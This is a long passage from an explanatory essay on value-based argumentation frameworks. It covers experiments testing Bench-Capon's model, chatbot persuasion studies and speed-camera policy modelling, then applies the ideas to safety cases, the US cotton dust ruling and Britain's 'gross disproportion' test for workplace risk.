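- *Illegal* (legality): however, the investigators obtained the evidence illegally, so the court cannot use it to convict X.

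*Illegal* attacks *Guilty*. Nothing attacks *Illegal*, so on Bench-Capon's account it is objectively acceptable, meaning that every audience should accept it. People who rank legality at least as high as evidence should accept only *Illegal*, and people who rank evidence higher should accept both arguments. But 45% of the students accepted only *Guilty*, 27% accepted only *Illegal*, and 14% accepted both.

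The most relevant students are the 27 who agreed with those value labels and ranked evidence at least as high as legality. The VAF's prediction was correct for six of them. Bodanza and Freidin hypothesized that the arguments still conflict when the attack fails, so people who put evidence first will keep *Guilty* and drop *Illegal*. Eight of the nine students they report as putting evidence first did so.

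The reported 85% success rate for this hypothesis among the 27 people counts anyone who accepted at most one argument as a success. As first stated, the hypothesis also predicts that people who rank the two values equally will choose *Illegal*, but only five did, while nine chose *Guilty*. By that standard, it was right about 13 of the 27, still twice as many as the VAF.

The students' reluctance to accept both arguments seems reasonable. A judge who accepted both *Guilty* and *Illegal* would hold that the court should convict on this evidence and that it cannot use this evidence to convict, and no one could act on both views. In the insulin dispute, by contrast, *A* and *B* can both be accepted when *B*'s attack on *A* fails, because Hal may have infringed a property right and still have been justified.

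The fourth experiment tested whether sympathy for the accused sways people. Each of 74 students judged two trials with the same structure. In one, a first piece of evidence suggested X was innocent, a second piece, combined with the first, showed he was guilty, and a third argument excluded the second piece as illegal. In the other trial, guilt and innocence were swapped.

The VAF predicts two winning arguments for every ranking, and its exact predictions were right for none of the students. This is a poor test of the model. The acceptance rates of the three arguments add up to little more than 100%, so nearly all the students must have picked a single winner, which a model that predicts pairs could not match. Predictions from values alone were right for about 77% of the students who saw the acquittal version first and 64% of the others.

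Fifteen students, about a fifth of the total, changed the relative importance they gave to evidence and legality between the two trials. They tended to shift towards whichever value helped the accused. This is only weak evidence of a framing effect, because so few students changed and acceptance of the arguments did not differ significantly between the trials.

### Arguments with more than one value

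Bench-Capon gives each argument exactly one value. In the first experiment, 94% of the students linked *B* to property alone and 72% linked *A* to life alone, but they disagreed about *C*, which Bench-Capon links to property. For *C*, 38% chose life alone, 31% chose both values, 30% chose neither, and only one student chose property alone. (A table in the paper lists 16% for property alone, but the text reports one participant, which fits the paper's other figures.) In the second experiment, which used a clearer form, 27% still linked *C* to both values.

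One of the two repairs Bodanza and Freidin define is the multi-value framework (MVAF), in which the function *vals* assigns each argument a set of values. An attack by *x* on *y* fails for an audience only if *y* promotes some value that the audience ranks above every value promoted by *x*.

Their quantitative version (QMVAF) replaces the ranking with numbers. Each argument promotes each value to some degree, the audience gives each value an importance, and the strength of an argument is

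strength(*x*) = Σ (degree to which *x* promotes *v*) × (importance of *v*), summed over all values *v*.

An attack fails only if its target is the stronger argument.

The two repairs can give different results. Suppose a student rates life at 9 and property at 6, and thinks *C* promotes both values while *D* promotes only life. In the MVAF, *D* defeats *C* because *C* promotes nothing that ranks above life. In the QMVAF, if an argument promotes a value either fully or not at all, *C* has strength 15 against *D*'s 9, so *D*'s attack fails and Martina has to replace the insulin. Any rating for property above zero would have had the same effect. Under this rule, a debater can stop an argument from being defeated by finding one more minor value for it to promote, which seems too easy.

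Neither repair predicted the students' judgements better than the plain VAF did. The MVAF scored 66.8% in the first experiment, and both repairs scored 67.7% in the second. Their advantage is that they apply to everyone, whereas the plain VAF did not apply to 17 of the 62 students in the second experiment.

Kaci and van der Torre (2008), in *Preference-based argumentation*, start from each value and list the arguments that promote it, so ranking one value above another means ranking one set of arguments above another. There are several ways to rank the sets. The strictest, which they find implicit in Bench-Capon, puts every argument for the higher value above every argument for the lower one. This is impossible if argument *C* promotes both life and property, because *C* would have to rank above itself.

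They concentrate on two weaker readings, since any preference in the strict sense can be rewritten as a set of preferences under either weaker reading. The first requires the best argument for the higher value to beat every argument for the lower value, and then places each argument as high as that allows. The second requires every argument for the higher value to beat the worst argument for the lower value, and places each argument as low as possible.

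For an audience that puts property first and sees both values in *C*, the two readings give opposite verdicts on the same arguments with the same value ranking. On the best-argument reading, only *B* is at the top, and *C* is level with *A* and *D*. *D* then defeats *C*, *B* defeats *A*, and Martina was wrong to take the insulin. On the worst-argument reading, *C* joins *B* at the top, so *D*'s attack on *C* fails, *C* defeats *B*, and Martina was justified.

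Kaci and van der Torre say that judging an argument only by the highest value it promotes is ad hoc, and the MVAF does something similar. Their own method has a firmer basis in the logic of preferences, but it would require an audience to say which reading of its preferences it means, which few people could do.

### Which way the attack runs

The VAF can be defended against the trial experiment. If *Guilty* and *Illegal* attack each other, people who put evidence first should accept only *Guilty*, and people who rank the values equally may accept either one. These predictions match at least 22 of the 27 students. The model would then have failed only because the experimenters drew the attack in one direction instead of both.

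The students' answers do not support this defence, since 70% said that *Illegal* attacks *Guilty* and only 18% said the reverse. But "attack" is a technical word, and the students were asked whether one argument "is used to attack" the other, which some may have taken as a question about the speaker's intention. Bench-Capon has no fixed rule for the direction of attacks either. He draws an attack in one direction when the speaker seems to mean it that way, and in another 2003 paper he drew *A*, *B* and *C* as a ring instead of a chain.

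Other researchers have run into the same difficulty. *Empirical Evaluation of Abstract Argumentation* (Polberg and Hunter, 2018) reports that people reading a dialogue often saw different relations between the statements from those the experimenters intended, and relied on personal knowledge that they did not always disclose. *New Experiments on Reinstatement and Gradual Acceptability of Arguments* (Bezou Vrakatseli, Prakken and Janssen, 2021) gives the example of a couple choosing a car. "We can't afford an SUV" looks like a one-way attack on "we should buy an SUV; it's the right choice for us", but readers could equally take the two as opposite conclusions that attack each other. When people's answers differ from a model's, the model may misdescribe their reasoning, or the experimenter's graph may not match how they understood the arguments.

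One remedy is to show people the graph, as Cramer and Guillaume (2019) did in *Empirical Study on Human Evaluation of Complex Argumentation Frameworks* because their arguments were long and complicated. In their study, Dung's cautious grounded standard and a more demanding one called CF2 best predicted people's judgements. Nobody seems to have repeated the insulin or trial experiments while showing participants the graph.

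All of Bodanza and Freidin's participants were students from one city, and those in the first experiment were mostly between 18 and 20. They judged very few scenarios, which Bodanza and Freidin acknowledge as a limitation. Safety regulators, whose job includes reading arguments and objections, may not answer the same way.

### Cycling, tuition fees and changing minds

Other experiments have tested whether knowing what people care about helps to persuade them. Hadoux and Hunter (2019), in *Comfort or safety?*, collected 51 arguments about cycling in the city and sorted them by eight concerns, such as health, safety, time and comfort. Concerns resemble values, but Hadoux and Hunter's program used them to choose which argument to present next, whereas a value in a VAF can block an attack.

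Eighteen people agreed moderately well about which concern went with which argument. People found it harder to rank the concerns. Of 49 people who compared them in pairs, 27 gave so many circular, tied or incomparable answers that no concern or group of concerns ranked above the rest. This limits where Bench-Capon's theorem applies, because it guarantees a single verdict only for an audience with a complete ranking.

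Hadoux and Hunter then had a chatbot argue that people should cycle to work. For 50 people it chose the arguments that best fitted their predicted concerns, and for 49 it chose at random:

| Change in belief | Matched to concerns | Random |
|---|---|---|
| Towards cycling | 26% | 22% |
| Away from cycling | 12% | 24% |
| Average, on a scale from −5 to 5 | +0.33 | −0.06 |

They report a significant difference, with *p* below 0.035, but their test treats the first group's percentages as exact. If we treat both groups as samples, the same counts give *p* of about 0.27, so chance could easily explain the gap.

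A larger study, *Strategic Argumentation Dialogues for Persuasion* (Hadoux, Hunter and Polberg, 2021), tested a chatbot that argued about university tuition fees and chose arguments to fit users' beliefs as well as their concerns. This tailored chatbot changed its 126 users' views by a statistically significant amount, while one that chose arguments at random, with 119 users, did not. Yet the average shifts were nearly equal, at 0.16 and 0.14 on a scale from −3 to 3. In 104 of the tailored conversations, the chatbot answered every objection and so won under Dung's model, but more than a third of those users moved away from its position.

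Evidence from ordinary debate is also mixed. Van der Meer and Jonker (2023), in *Do Differences in Values Influence Disagreements in Online Discussions?*, found that differences between people's values were associated with disagreement only in specific cases. Vuyyuru and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Persuasion in Online Conversations Is Associated with Alignment in Expressed Human Values*, used a language model to label the values in conversations from 2013 to 2015 on a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and publicly credit anyone who changes it. The odds of a change of mind were about a third lower when the two sides' values over the whole exchange were one standard deviation further apart. Distance in the opening exchange made no significant difference.

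This fits Bench-Capon and Dunne's advice to argue from the other side's values. It also fits the opposite explanation, that people who have already changed their minds start to talk like the person who convinced them.

### Describing reasoners and advising them

Bench-Capon meant objective acceptability as a standard of rational acceptance, so a survey of what people actually accept cannot directly refute it. Bezou Vrakatseli and colleagues compare this to probability, where people make notorious mistakes but nobody concludes that the theory is wrong. However, they think a standard of reasoning should use concepts that come naturally to people, so that it is not too hard to follow.

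Bench-Capon and his colleagues also used the model descriptively in 2012, when they applied it to economic games in which one player decides how to share a sum of money. *An approach to Decision Making based on Dynamic Argumentation Systems* (2019) says that work aimed to fit people's actual decisions well. If the model is meant to describe how people decide, the students' answers are direct evidence against it, although a defender can explain some of them. For instance, if a new description of a trial brings different arguments to mind, the verdict may change because the graph has changed.

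Experiments can also help improve the normative model by revealing verdicts that look like bad advice. The trial is the best example, because under the model people who put evidence first should accept both *Guilty* and *Illegal*, and no court could act on both. Bodanza and Freidin suggest reversing an attack when it fails, so that for these people *Guilty* would defeat *Illegal*. But with the same change, people who put life first would have to reject *B*, so they could no longer say that Hal infringed Carla's rights but was justified. One could reverse a failed attack only when nobody could act on both arguments, but the graph does not record which attacks those are.

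## Speed cameras: where the arguments and their values come from

In the insulin dispute, Bench-Capon chose the arguments, the attacks between them and their values by hand, and the students in Bahía Blanca disagreed with several of his choices. *Semantic Models for Policy Deliberation*, by Atkinson, Bench-Capon and colleagues, derives all three from a description of the situation. Its example is whether the British government should install speed cameras to reduce road deaths. The values are life, the government's budget, freedom (here mostly privacy) and compliance with the law.

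### A template for arguments about action

Atkinson and Bench-Capon discuss an example from the philosopher Anthony Kenny. Someone has to be in London at 4.15, and the 2.30 train would get them there, so they decide to catch it. Both premises may be true and the decision still poor, because there may be a better train, or something more important to do than go to London. To compare the alternatives, we need to know why the person wants to be in London, and Kenny's argument leaves that out.

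Atkinson's template, or argumentation scheme, puts the reason in. It has five parts, which for the cameras are:

- **Circumstances**: many motorists break the speed limits, there are too many road deaths, and the government respects privacy.
- **Action**: the government should install speed cameras.
- **Result**: motorists obey the limits, fewer people die, and the cameras intrude on privacy.
- **Goal**: an acceptable number of road deaths.
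- **Value**: life.

The result includes every change, wanted or not. The goal is the part people want, and the value is their reason for wanting it. *Abstract Argumentation and Values* (Bench-Capon and Atkinson, 2009) illustrates the difference between goals and values with two people travelling to a conference in Paris. Both have the goal of getting there, but one prefers the plane for its speed and the other the train for its comfort.

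Every argument built on the template names one value, so nobody has to label it afterwards. An action that promotes two values produces two arguments. This avoids the problem with Hal's compensation, which many students linked to both life and property. The two arguments don't combine into a stronger one, so if an audience ranks freedom above both life and compliance, the privacy objection defeats each argument for cameras.

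The template comes with 17 critical questions, each of which is a way to attack an argument. These matter most for the cameras:

| Dispute about | Critical question | For the cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | Are the circumstances as described? | Do many motorists speed? |
| Consequences | Will the action have the stated result? | Does slower traffic mean fewer deaths? |
| Consequences | Will other people act as expected? | Will motorists slow down? |
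| Values | Does the action harm another value? | Do cameras intrude on privacy? |
| Values | Is there another way to promote the value? | Could the government educate drivers instead? |
| Values | Is the value a legitimate one? | Does compliance matter for its own sake? |

Atkinson and Bench-Capon (2007), in *Action-Based Alternating Transition Systems for Arguments about Action*, sort the questions slightly differently, by the stage of reasoning at which they arise. Eight concern what to include in the description of the problem, two concern the current situation and what other people will do, and seven concern the choice of action. Bench-Capon, Atkinson and Wyner, in *Using Argumentation to Structure E-Participation in Policy Making*, explain why the stage matters. People who disagree about the description need different models, and people who disagree about the situation need evidence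 or at least an agreed assumption, but disagreement about the choice of action is to be expected.

### From joint actions to arguments

The description is a network of states. Three yes-or-no statements define each state: whether the number of road deaths is acceptable, whether many motorists speed, and whether the government respects privacy. An arrow from one state to another stands for a joint action, which is what all the participants do at the same time. The government can install cameras, educate drivers or do nothing, and motorists can slow down or carry on as before. A third participant, called Nature, represents uncertainty about whether deaths will fall.

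Atkinson and colleagues build the network up from the sort of replies that a public consultation might attract. Road safety campaigners propose cameras. Sceptics deny that speeding causes deaths, so the modellers add Nature. Supporters answer that obeying the law is worthwhile anyway, which adds compliance as a value. Another group prefers education, which would go over budget, and civil liberties groups raise privacy. The final model has six joint actions:

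| Government | Motorists | Do deaths fall? | Promotes | Harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | Keep speeding | No | – | – |
| Installs cameras | Keep speeding | No | Budget | Freedom |
| Installs cameras | Slow down | Yes | Life, compliance | Freedom |
| Installs cameras | Slow down | No | Compliance | Freedom |
| Educates drivers | Slow down | Yes | Life, compliance | Budget |
| Educates drivers | Keep speeding | Yes | Life | Budget |

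(Cameras help the budget only if motorists ignore them, because the fines then bring in more than expected.)

Each entry under "Promotes" yields an argument for the action in that row, and each entry under "Harms" yields an argument against it. After merging duplicates, we have seven:

- *Cameras for life*, *Cameras for compliance* and *Cameras for income*, which promote life, compliance and budget.
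- *Education for life* and *Education for compliance*, which promote life and compliance.
- *Privacy* (freedom): the government should not install cameras, because they intrude on privacy.
- *Cost* (budget): the government should not educate drivers, because that would exceed the budget.

*Privacy* attacks all three arguments for cameras, and *Cost* attacks both arguments for education. Arguments for cameras and arguments for education attack each other because the government can do only one of the two in the model. The published list omits the attacks between *Cameras for income* and the education arguments, but the same reasoning requires them. Any argument that relies on a particular response from motorists or Nature is attacked by a factual objection that the response may be different.

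Bench-Capon and colleagues store the table in a database, where a short query returns every argument for or against an action. An official therefore can't leave out the objections to a favourite policy, but whoever writes the table still has a lot of influence over which arguments appear. Deaths fall in both rows for education, so of the arguments for a policy, only *Education for life* faces no factual objection. Anyone who doubts that lessons make drivers safer would need a new row in the table before the query could return that objection.

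The statements that define the states can also mix fact with judgement, as the claim that the risk to Carla is negligible does. One example is the statement that there are "more road deaths than there should be". The modeller has to separate the fact from the judgement before labelling anything a fact.

Parties may also disagree about what the labels mean. A motorist might say that a camera that photographs only speeding cars doesn't intrude on anyone's privacy. Atkinson and Bench-Capon (2016), in *States, goals and values*, extend the model to record such differences over what counts as promoting a value.

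In *Value-Based Reasoning in ASPIC+*, Wallner, Wyner and Zurek let values affect which arguments each party makes. Each party scores statements against its values and sets a minimum score for each value. If a statement falls below any minimum, the party won't argue from it and argues for its negation instead. Established facts are exempt. Wallner and colleagues see this as a complement to Bench-Capon's model, in which all audiences share one graph.

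### Facts first, then rankings

Before comparing values, Atkinson and colleagues ask whether cameras would make motorists slow down and whether slower traffic would reduce deaths. They suggest looking at pilot studies, other countries' experience and accident statistics, but for the example they assume that both answers are yes. This rules out *Cameras for income*, which depends on motorists continuing to speed.

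No argument attacks *Privacy* or *Cost*, so every audience accepts both. *Privacy* defeats an argument for cameras unless the audience ranks that argument's value above freedom. Similarly, *Cost* defeats an argument for education unless the audience ranks that argument's value above budget.

| Ranking, highest first | Does *Privacy* rule out cameras? | Does *Cost* rule out education? | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
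| Budget, life, freedom, compliance | No | Yes | Cameras |
| Freedom, life, budget, compliance | Yes | No | Education |
| Budget, freedom, life, compliance | Yes | Yes | Neither |
| Freedom, budget, life, compliance | Yes | Yes | Neither |
| Life, freedom, budget, compliance | No | No | Either |
| Life, budget, freedom, compliance | No | No | Either |

For the fourth ranking, both the original paper and Atkinson and Bench-Capon's later survey give education as the policy. This must be a mistake, because *Education for life* promotes life, *Cost* defends the budget, and this audience ranks budget above life, so *Cost* defeats *Education for life*. They use the same rule to reject education in the first row. They probably meant the second ranking, which puts life above budget and leads to education.

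The four values have 24 complete rankings. Four lead to cameras, four to education and four to neither. The twelve that put life or compliance first allow either policy. Bench-Capon's single-verdict theorem doesn't apply to these twelve, because both policies promote the same top value and so their arguments form a cycle within that value.

Atkinson and colleagues would break the tie between cameras and education in favour of education. *Privacy* would then no longer have to stand beside an argument that it attacks. But *Cost* would have to stand beside *Education for life*, which it attacks, so choosing education only exchanges one overridden objection for another. It would be more consistent to pick the policy whose overridden objection matters less to the audience. This favours education if freedom ranks above budget and cameras if budget ranks above freedom. (If the government finds more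 money and education no longer exceeds the budget, *Cost* is false and education wins outright.)

Now suppose that motorists ignore the cameras. An audience with the first ranking in the table still wants cameras, but it now accepts *Cameras for income* instead of *Cameras for life*. Critics of speed cameras often suspect that the real purpose was always to collect fines. Atkinson and colleagues leave this suspicion out of the graph because it challenges the government's justification but not the action. Motorists' disregard for the cameras breaks the tie for audiences that put life first, because only education would now save lives. With the missing attacks restored, they all choose education. A pilot study of motorists' behaviour would therefore be very useful to these audiences, but it wouldn't change the policy of the audience that puts budget first and life second.

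### Finding out where people disagree

To use any of this, a government has to know which facts people doubt and how they rank the values. Petitions are a poor way to find out. Bench-Capon and colleagues describe a popular British petition against a lower national speed limit, which argued both that the limit would not reduce deaths and that it would cut carbon emissions too little to be worthwhile. Someone who signed it might have believed only one of these. (They also quote Samuel Johnson, who complained in the eighteenth century that one man signs a petition to vex the parson and another to show that he can write.)

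PARMENIDES, a consultation website from the University of Liverpool, presents a policy in the form of Atkinson's template, without telling users about the template, and then asks them the critical questions one page at a time. In the speed camera version, users first say whether fatal accidents are a cause for concern. Later pages ask about the current situation, the values, the link between goals and values, the effects of the action and possible alternatives. Most answers are yes or no, and officials can see which step attracts the most disagreement. Its developers also tried it on the ban on fox hunting and the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

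A later version, the Structured Consultation Tool, responds to disagreement. If a user denies that there are too many accidents, it shows the statistics, which the user can also dispute. If a user prefers education, it shows that education is over budget. On the last page, the user ranks the values. An official could then distinguish people who think cameras don't work, whom more evidence might persuade, from people who already accept that cameras work but object to the surveillance.

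There is little evidence that these tools help, since Bench-Capon and colleagues report only small-scale evaluations. Early users found the system easy to use but wanted to propose their own policies, so the developers built a second tool that generates objections to a citizen's proposal. Both tools depend on a model built in advance, and counting answers does not by itself produce a single ranking for the public.

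### Objections that nobody has answered

The audience that ranks budget first, then life, freedom and compliance accepts *Cameras for life*. It also accepts *Privacy*, because nothing attacks it, even though the first argument concludes that the government should install cameras and the second that it should not. Amgoud and Vesic (2011), in *A new approach for preference-based argumentation frameworks*, object to this feature of Bench-Capon's model and similar ones. They argue that a set of accepted arguments should form a coherent point of view, which it cannot do if it contains both sides of a conflict. The problem arises only when an attack runs one way. If two arguments attack each other and one attack fails, the other attack still prevents the audience from accepting both.

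One of their examples, put in plain words, has three statements: it rained last night, the street is dry, and rain always leaves the street wet. These can't all be true, because the second and third together imply that it didn't rain. Suppose we are most certain of the first. The attack on it from the other two then fails, but the argument that it didn't rain survives, so we can end up accepting both that it rained and that it did not.

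*Rich preference-based argumentation frameworks* (Amgoud and Vesic, 2014) proposes reversing an attack when its target is stronger, a change that Bodanza and Freidin later suggested after the trial experiment. For example, an expert says that a violin is expensive because Stradivari made it, and a three-year-old says that Stradivari did not make it. Ignoring the child's attack would leave both arguments accepted, but reversing it lets the expert's argument defeat the child's.

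Atkinson and Bench-Capon reply that this repair treats an objection as refuted when we must still acknowledge it, even though we don't follow it. The travellers to Paris may well choose the train because it is more comfortable, but the plane's greater speed remains a good reason to fly.

Both sides are right about their own examples. The rain and violin examples concern facts, and a person can't coherently accept both sides of a factual dispute. Bench-Capon's model already prevents this, because all factual arguments share the highest value, so no ranking of values can block an attack between them. With the violin, as with Carla's insulin, somebody still has to add evidence to overcome a bare denial. A person can coherently accept reasons on both sides in the speed camera and train examples, because these concern choices.

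Reversing attacks would also give a strange result for the cameras. If an audience ranked budget first, then life, freedom and compliance, *Cameras for life* would defeat *Privacy*. But *Privacy* was the only argument that kept this audience from accepting *Cameras for compliance*, so the audience would now also accept that better compliance justifies the cameras, even though it ranks freedom above compliance.

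The reply depends on reading *Privacy* as a reason against cameras, although *Privacy* is written as a verdict in the template. This reading works less well for a strict rule, such as the ban on illegal evidence in the trial experiment.

### Outranked objections in a safety case

The same distinction is useful in a safety case. On the imaginary railway, an operator that ranks access to transport above life accepts *Open now*, and *Wait* disappears from the arguments that it accepts. Atkinson's template would generate a further argument, because opening now promotes access but also harms life:

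- *Collision risk* (life): the operator should not open the line this summer, because a collision is more likely until the backup system is in place.

*Collision risk* attacks *Open now*, and nothing attacks *Collision risk*. For residents who rank life above access, *Collision risk* defeats *Open now*. The attack fails for the operator, who still accepts *Collision risk* as a drawback of opening early.

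The safety case should record *Collision risk* differently from *Old version*, the claim that the engineers had tested different software. The operator answered *Old version* with the version records, so that objection will be valid only if the records turn out to be wrong. No evidence has answered *Collision risk*, so it applies again when somebody who ranks the values differently reads the case. If the operator lists both objections as closed, a regulator can't tell which one the operator dismissed because of its own priorities. A better entry for *Collision risk* would name the residual risk, the value it threatens, the value that outranked that one and the people whose ranking decided the matter.

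The reviewer should also ask the critical question about other people's behaviour. If the operator answers *Collision risk* by promising that trains will run slowly until the backup arrives, that answer relies on train drivers obeying a temporary speed limit, just as the case for cameras relies on motorists slowing down. The reviewer should ask for evidence that the train drivers will obey it.

An outranked objection also differs from the residual doubts that Assurance 2.0 allows, because a developer may accept a residual doubt for being small, while an outranked objection can be any size. Atkinson's model records whether an action promotes or harms a value but not by how much, so an audience that ranks life above freedom accepts cameras that save one life in ten years as readily as cameras that save a thousand a year. The entry in the safety case therefore also needs to state the size of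 the risk. A regulator might rank access to transport above a risk of one collision in 10,000 years, but not above a risk of one in ten years.

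## Workplace safety law: when a statute fixes the ranking

The regulator of the imaginary railway can put either life or access to transport first, but statutes often limit this choice for real regulators. In 1970 the US Congress passed the Occupational Safety and Health Act. In *American Textile Manufacturers Institute, Inc. v. Donovan* (1981), a case about cotton dust, the Supreme Court decided whether Congress had ranked workers' health above the cost of protecting it.

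Workers who breathe cotton dust can develop byssinosis, known in its severe forms as brown lung. At first, they have chest tightness and shortness of breath on Mondays, after a weekend away from the mill. The symptoms may later spread to the rest of the week, and the worst cases end in permanent, disabling lung damage. According to estimates before the Court, at least 35,000 current and retired mill workers, or one in twelve, had the most disabling form.

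The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the agency that writes standards under the Act, issued new limits on fine cotton dust in 1978. The limits, averaged over eight hours, were 200 micrograms per cubic metre of air in yarn mills, 750 in weaving and 500 in the other processes. The industry wanted 500 for yarn as well. OSHA's data suggested that 25% of yarn workers would have byssinosis of at least the mildest grade at that limit, compared with 13% at 200. The mildest grade is a slight effect on breathing with no sign of lasting damage, though continued exposure probably makes it worse. Yarn-making employed between 126,000 and 200,000 people, so the stricter limit would spare roughly 15,000 to 24,000 of them. The unions asked for 100, which OSHA rejected as beyond the industry's technology.

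OSHA put the cost of its standard at $656.5 million. The mill owners argued that the Act required OSHA to show that the reduction in risk was significant in light of the cost. They denied that this meant putting a price on workers' lives, but the Secretary of Labor replied that nobody could meaningfully compare the two without doing so.

Under the Act, the Secretary must set the standard that "most adequately assures, to the extent feasible" that no employee's health suffers material impairment. Five of the eight justices who took part read "feasible" in its dictionary sense of "capable of being done". Justice Brennan wrote for them that Congress had placed workers' health "above all other considerations save those making attainment of this 'benefit' unachievable". OSHA therefore did not have to compare costs with benefits. Brennan added that Congress asks for such a comparison when it wants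 one, as it did in the Flood Control Act of 1936, which allows projects whose benefits exceed their estimated costs. He also quoted Senator Yarborough, who asked "too expensive for whom?" after hearing colleagues worry in 1970 about the expense of safety.

### Cotton dust as a graph

Four arguments are enough to draw the dispute over yarn mills:

- *Limit 100* (health): OSHA should set the limit at 100 micrograms, because the fewest workers would fall ill.
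- *Limit 200* (health): OSHA should set it at 200, because about half as many workers would fall ill as at 500.
- *Limit 500* (low cost): OSHA should set it at 500, because the extra protection is not worth what the mills would have to pay.
- *Out of reach* (fact): yarn mills do not have the technology to get down to 100.

A mill can have only one limit, so *Limit 500* and each of the two stricter limits attack each other. *Limit 100* also attacks *Limit 200*, but *Limit 200* doesn't attack *Limit 100*, because the Act requires the limit that protects workers "most adequately" and 200 micrograms protects them less than 100. *Out of reach* attacks *Limit 100*.

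Fact ranks highest for everyone, so every audience rejects *Limit 100*. An audience that ranks health above low cost accepts {*Out of reach*, *Limit 200*}, and one that ranks low cost above health accepts {*Out of reach*, *Limit 500*}. The two audiences can agree on how many workers will fall ill and how much the ventilation will cost. The Court chose between them by holding that anyone who sets limits on toxic materials under this Act must rank health above low cost.

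In the model, this removes a ranking from *P*, the set of possible audiences, much as Bench-Capon's rule about facts does. But ranking life above fact is wishful thinking, whereas a mill owner who still ranks low cost above health after the ruling has made no mistake. OSHA just can't act on the owner's ranking. A judge who privately agrees with the mill owner must still uphold *Limit 200*, because Congress supplied the ranking and the judge's task is to apply it.

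The Act's ranking also binds the Secretary of Labor. A new Secretary may have different priorities, but only Congress can change the ranking. The Court heard the case on 21 January 1981, the day after Ronald Reagan became president. The Secretary later asked the justices to send the standard back for reconsideration, and they declined.

The Act also restricts which values count. OSHA had ordered mills to move workers who could not wear a respirator to less dusty jobs, when these were available, without cutting their pay. It defended the pay guarantee mainly as a matter of fairness, and the Court rejected the guarantee because Congress had given OSHA no authority to repair unfairness unrelated to health. OSHA's lawyers had a better argument, that workers who fear a pay cut will hide their symptoms and go on breathing dust. This would have justified the guarantee on health grounds, but the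 agency had not given this reason when it issued the standard.

### What the Court left unsettled

The justices did much less to settle the facts. OSHA had no estimate of the cost of the standard it issued. A contractor, the Research Triangle Institute, had estimated that dust controls in textile mills would cost $1.1 billion. OSHA thought this was too high, partly because it included machines that process only synthetic fibres and make no cotton dust. OSHA instead adopted an industry estimate of $543 million and added smaller items to reach its total. The industry's engineers had assumed looser limits for some processes, but OSHA believed they had overestimated the cost of meeting those limits, so it treated their figure as reasonable for the stricter standard.

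Justice Stewart, dissenting, called this "unsupported speculation" and would have struck the standard down on that ground, without asking how Congress ranked the competing values. The majority asked only whether the court below had grossly misapplied the legal test for evidence, and found that it had not, without saying that the estimate was correct.

The majority could accept imprecise cost figures because of the ranking it had found. The Research Triangle Institute had concluded that even a stricter standard, costing $2.7 billion, would not seriously threaten the industry. Whether the mills must pay $656.5 million or four times as much therefore doesn't matter if the only question is whether they can bear the cost, but it could decide the case for anyone comparing costs with benefits. A ranking thus affects which facts people need to establish, and how precisely.

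Deciding what is "feasible" also takes some judgement. OSHA expected a few marginal mills to close, but still called the standard economically feasible because the industry as a whole would stay profitable and competitive. No study of the mills' accounts could establish how many closures would be too many. The Court did not decide whether a standard that threatened the whole industry's profits could count as feasible. So if *Out of reach* had been about money instead of technology, calling it a "fact" would have hidden a judgement about how much hardship is acceptable.

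Justice Rehnquist, joined by Chief Justice Burger, thought that Congress had not ranked the values. He thought the words "to the extent feasible" hid a disagreement, and that a bill that clearly required or clearly banned cost-benefit analysis would never have passed. He considered it unconstitutional for Congress to leave that choice to the Secretary. The debates give him some support. Senator Dominick had warned that an earlier draft could close every business in the country, and he then worked with its sponsors on wording that everyone could accept. But a compromise can still have a meaning, and this one makes health the goal and feasibility the limit on it, with no mention of weighing one against the other.

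### Gross disproportion

British law takes a different approach. In the 1940s a section of underground roadway collapsed and killed a miner named Edwards. The National Coal Board, which ran the mine, argued that shoring up the roadway would have been prohibitively expensive, according to the Barbados Labour Department's *Reasonably Practicable*. The mining legislation required precautions only so far as they were reasonably practicable. In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), Lord Justice Asquith explained that this meant the mine owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice in money, time or trouble needed to avert it, and may leave out a precaution only by showing "a gross disproportion between them".

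The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, still uses this test. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* (ALARP means "as low as reasonably practicable") gives two extreme examples. Spending £1 million would be grossly disproportionate if it saved five employees from bruised knees, but not if it prevented an explosion that could kill 150 people. An employer may have to pay for a measure even if its costs exceed its benefits, because the presumption is that the employer will adopt it.

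HSE also divides risks into three regions. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* draws the boundaries by a person's yearly risk of death:

| Region | Workers | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 | Above 1 in 10,000 |
| Tolerable, if as low as reasonably practicable | Between the limits | Between the limits |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in 1,000,000 | Below 1 in 1,000,000 |

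These figures are guidelines, not statutory limits, and the stricter figure for the public applies to people who have a risk imposed on them for the benefit of society. The average British worker's yearly risk of a fatal accident is below 1 in 100,000, which is why much of the argument is about risks in the middle region.

A worked example appears in UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a draft of HSE's checklist from the files of the pipeline operators' association. An explosion at a chemical plant would kill 20 people, seriously injure 40 and slightly injure 200. Its probability is 1 in 100,000 a year, and the plant will run for another 25 years. The draft values each death prevented at £1.25 million, each serious injury at £140,000 and each slight injury at £11,000, in 2003 money. The expected benefit of removing the risk entirely is:

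- deaths: 20 × £1,250,000 × 0.00001 × 25 = £6,250
- serious injuries: 40 × £140,000 × 0.00001 × 25 = £1,400
- slight injuries: 200 × £11,000 × 0.00001 × 25 = £550

The total is £8,200. The employer must then multiply it by a disproportion factor. HSE has no formula for when a disproportion becomes gross, but its nuclear inspectors start from rules of thumb: a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. Because this explosion would be so severe, the draft uses 10, so the company might reasonably have to spend up to about £82,000. The answer depends heavily on the factor:

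| Cost of the safeguard | Cost ÷ benefit | With a factor of 3 | With a factor of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| £20,000 | 2.4 | Required | Required |
| £50,000 | 6.1 | Not required | Required |
| £1,000,000 | 122 | Not required | Not required |

The inputs are also uncertain. According to the draft, they may be wrong by a factor of three or more, so a cost that exceeds the limit by a smaller factor is not compelling evidence that the company can refuse. Unless the company has already used cautious figures, a safeguard would therefore have to cost about £246,000 before the company's refusal looked secure.

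As in the cotton dust case, the rule restricts which values count. Under the draft, the company may count only its own costs, while the benefits include reduced risk to everyone. On the imaginary railway, an operator who opened early to give the towns transport could not count the towns' inconvenience as part of the sacrifice of waiting.

### Why a ranking cannot express this rule

Suppose that someone tries to write the British rule as a value-based framework, with two arguments about the chemical plant:

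- *Install* (life): the company should install the safeguard, because it removes the risk of an explosion.
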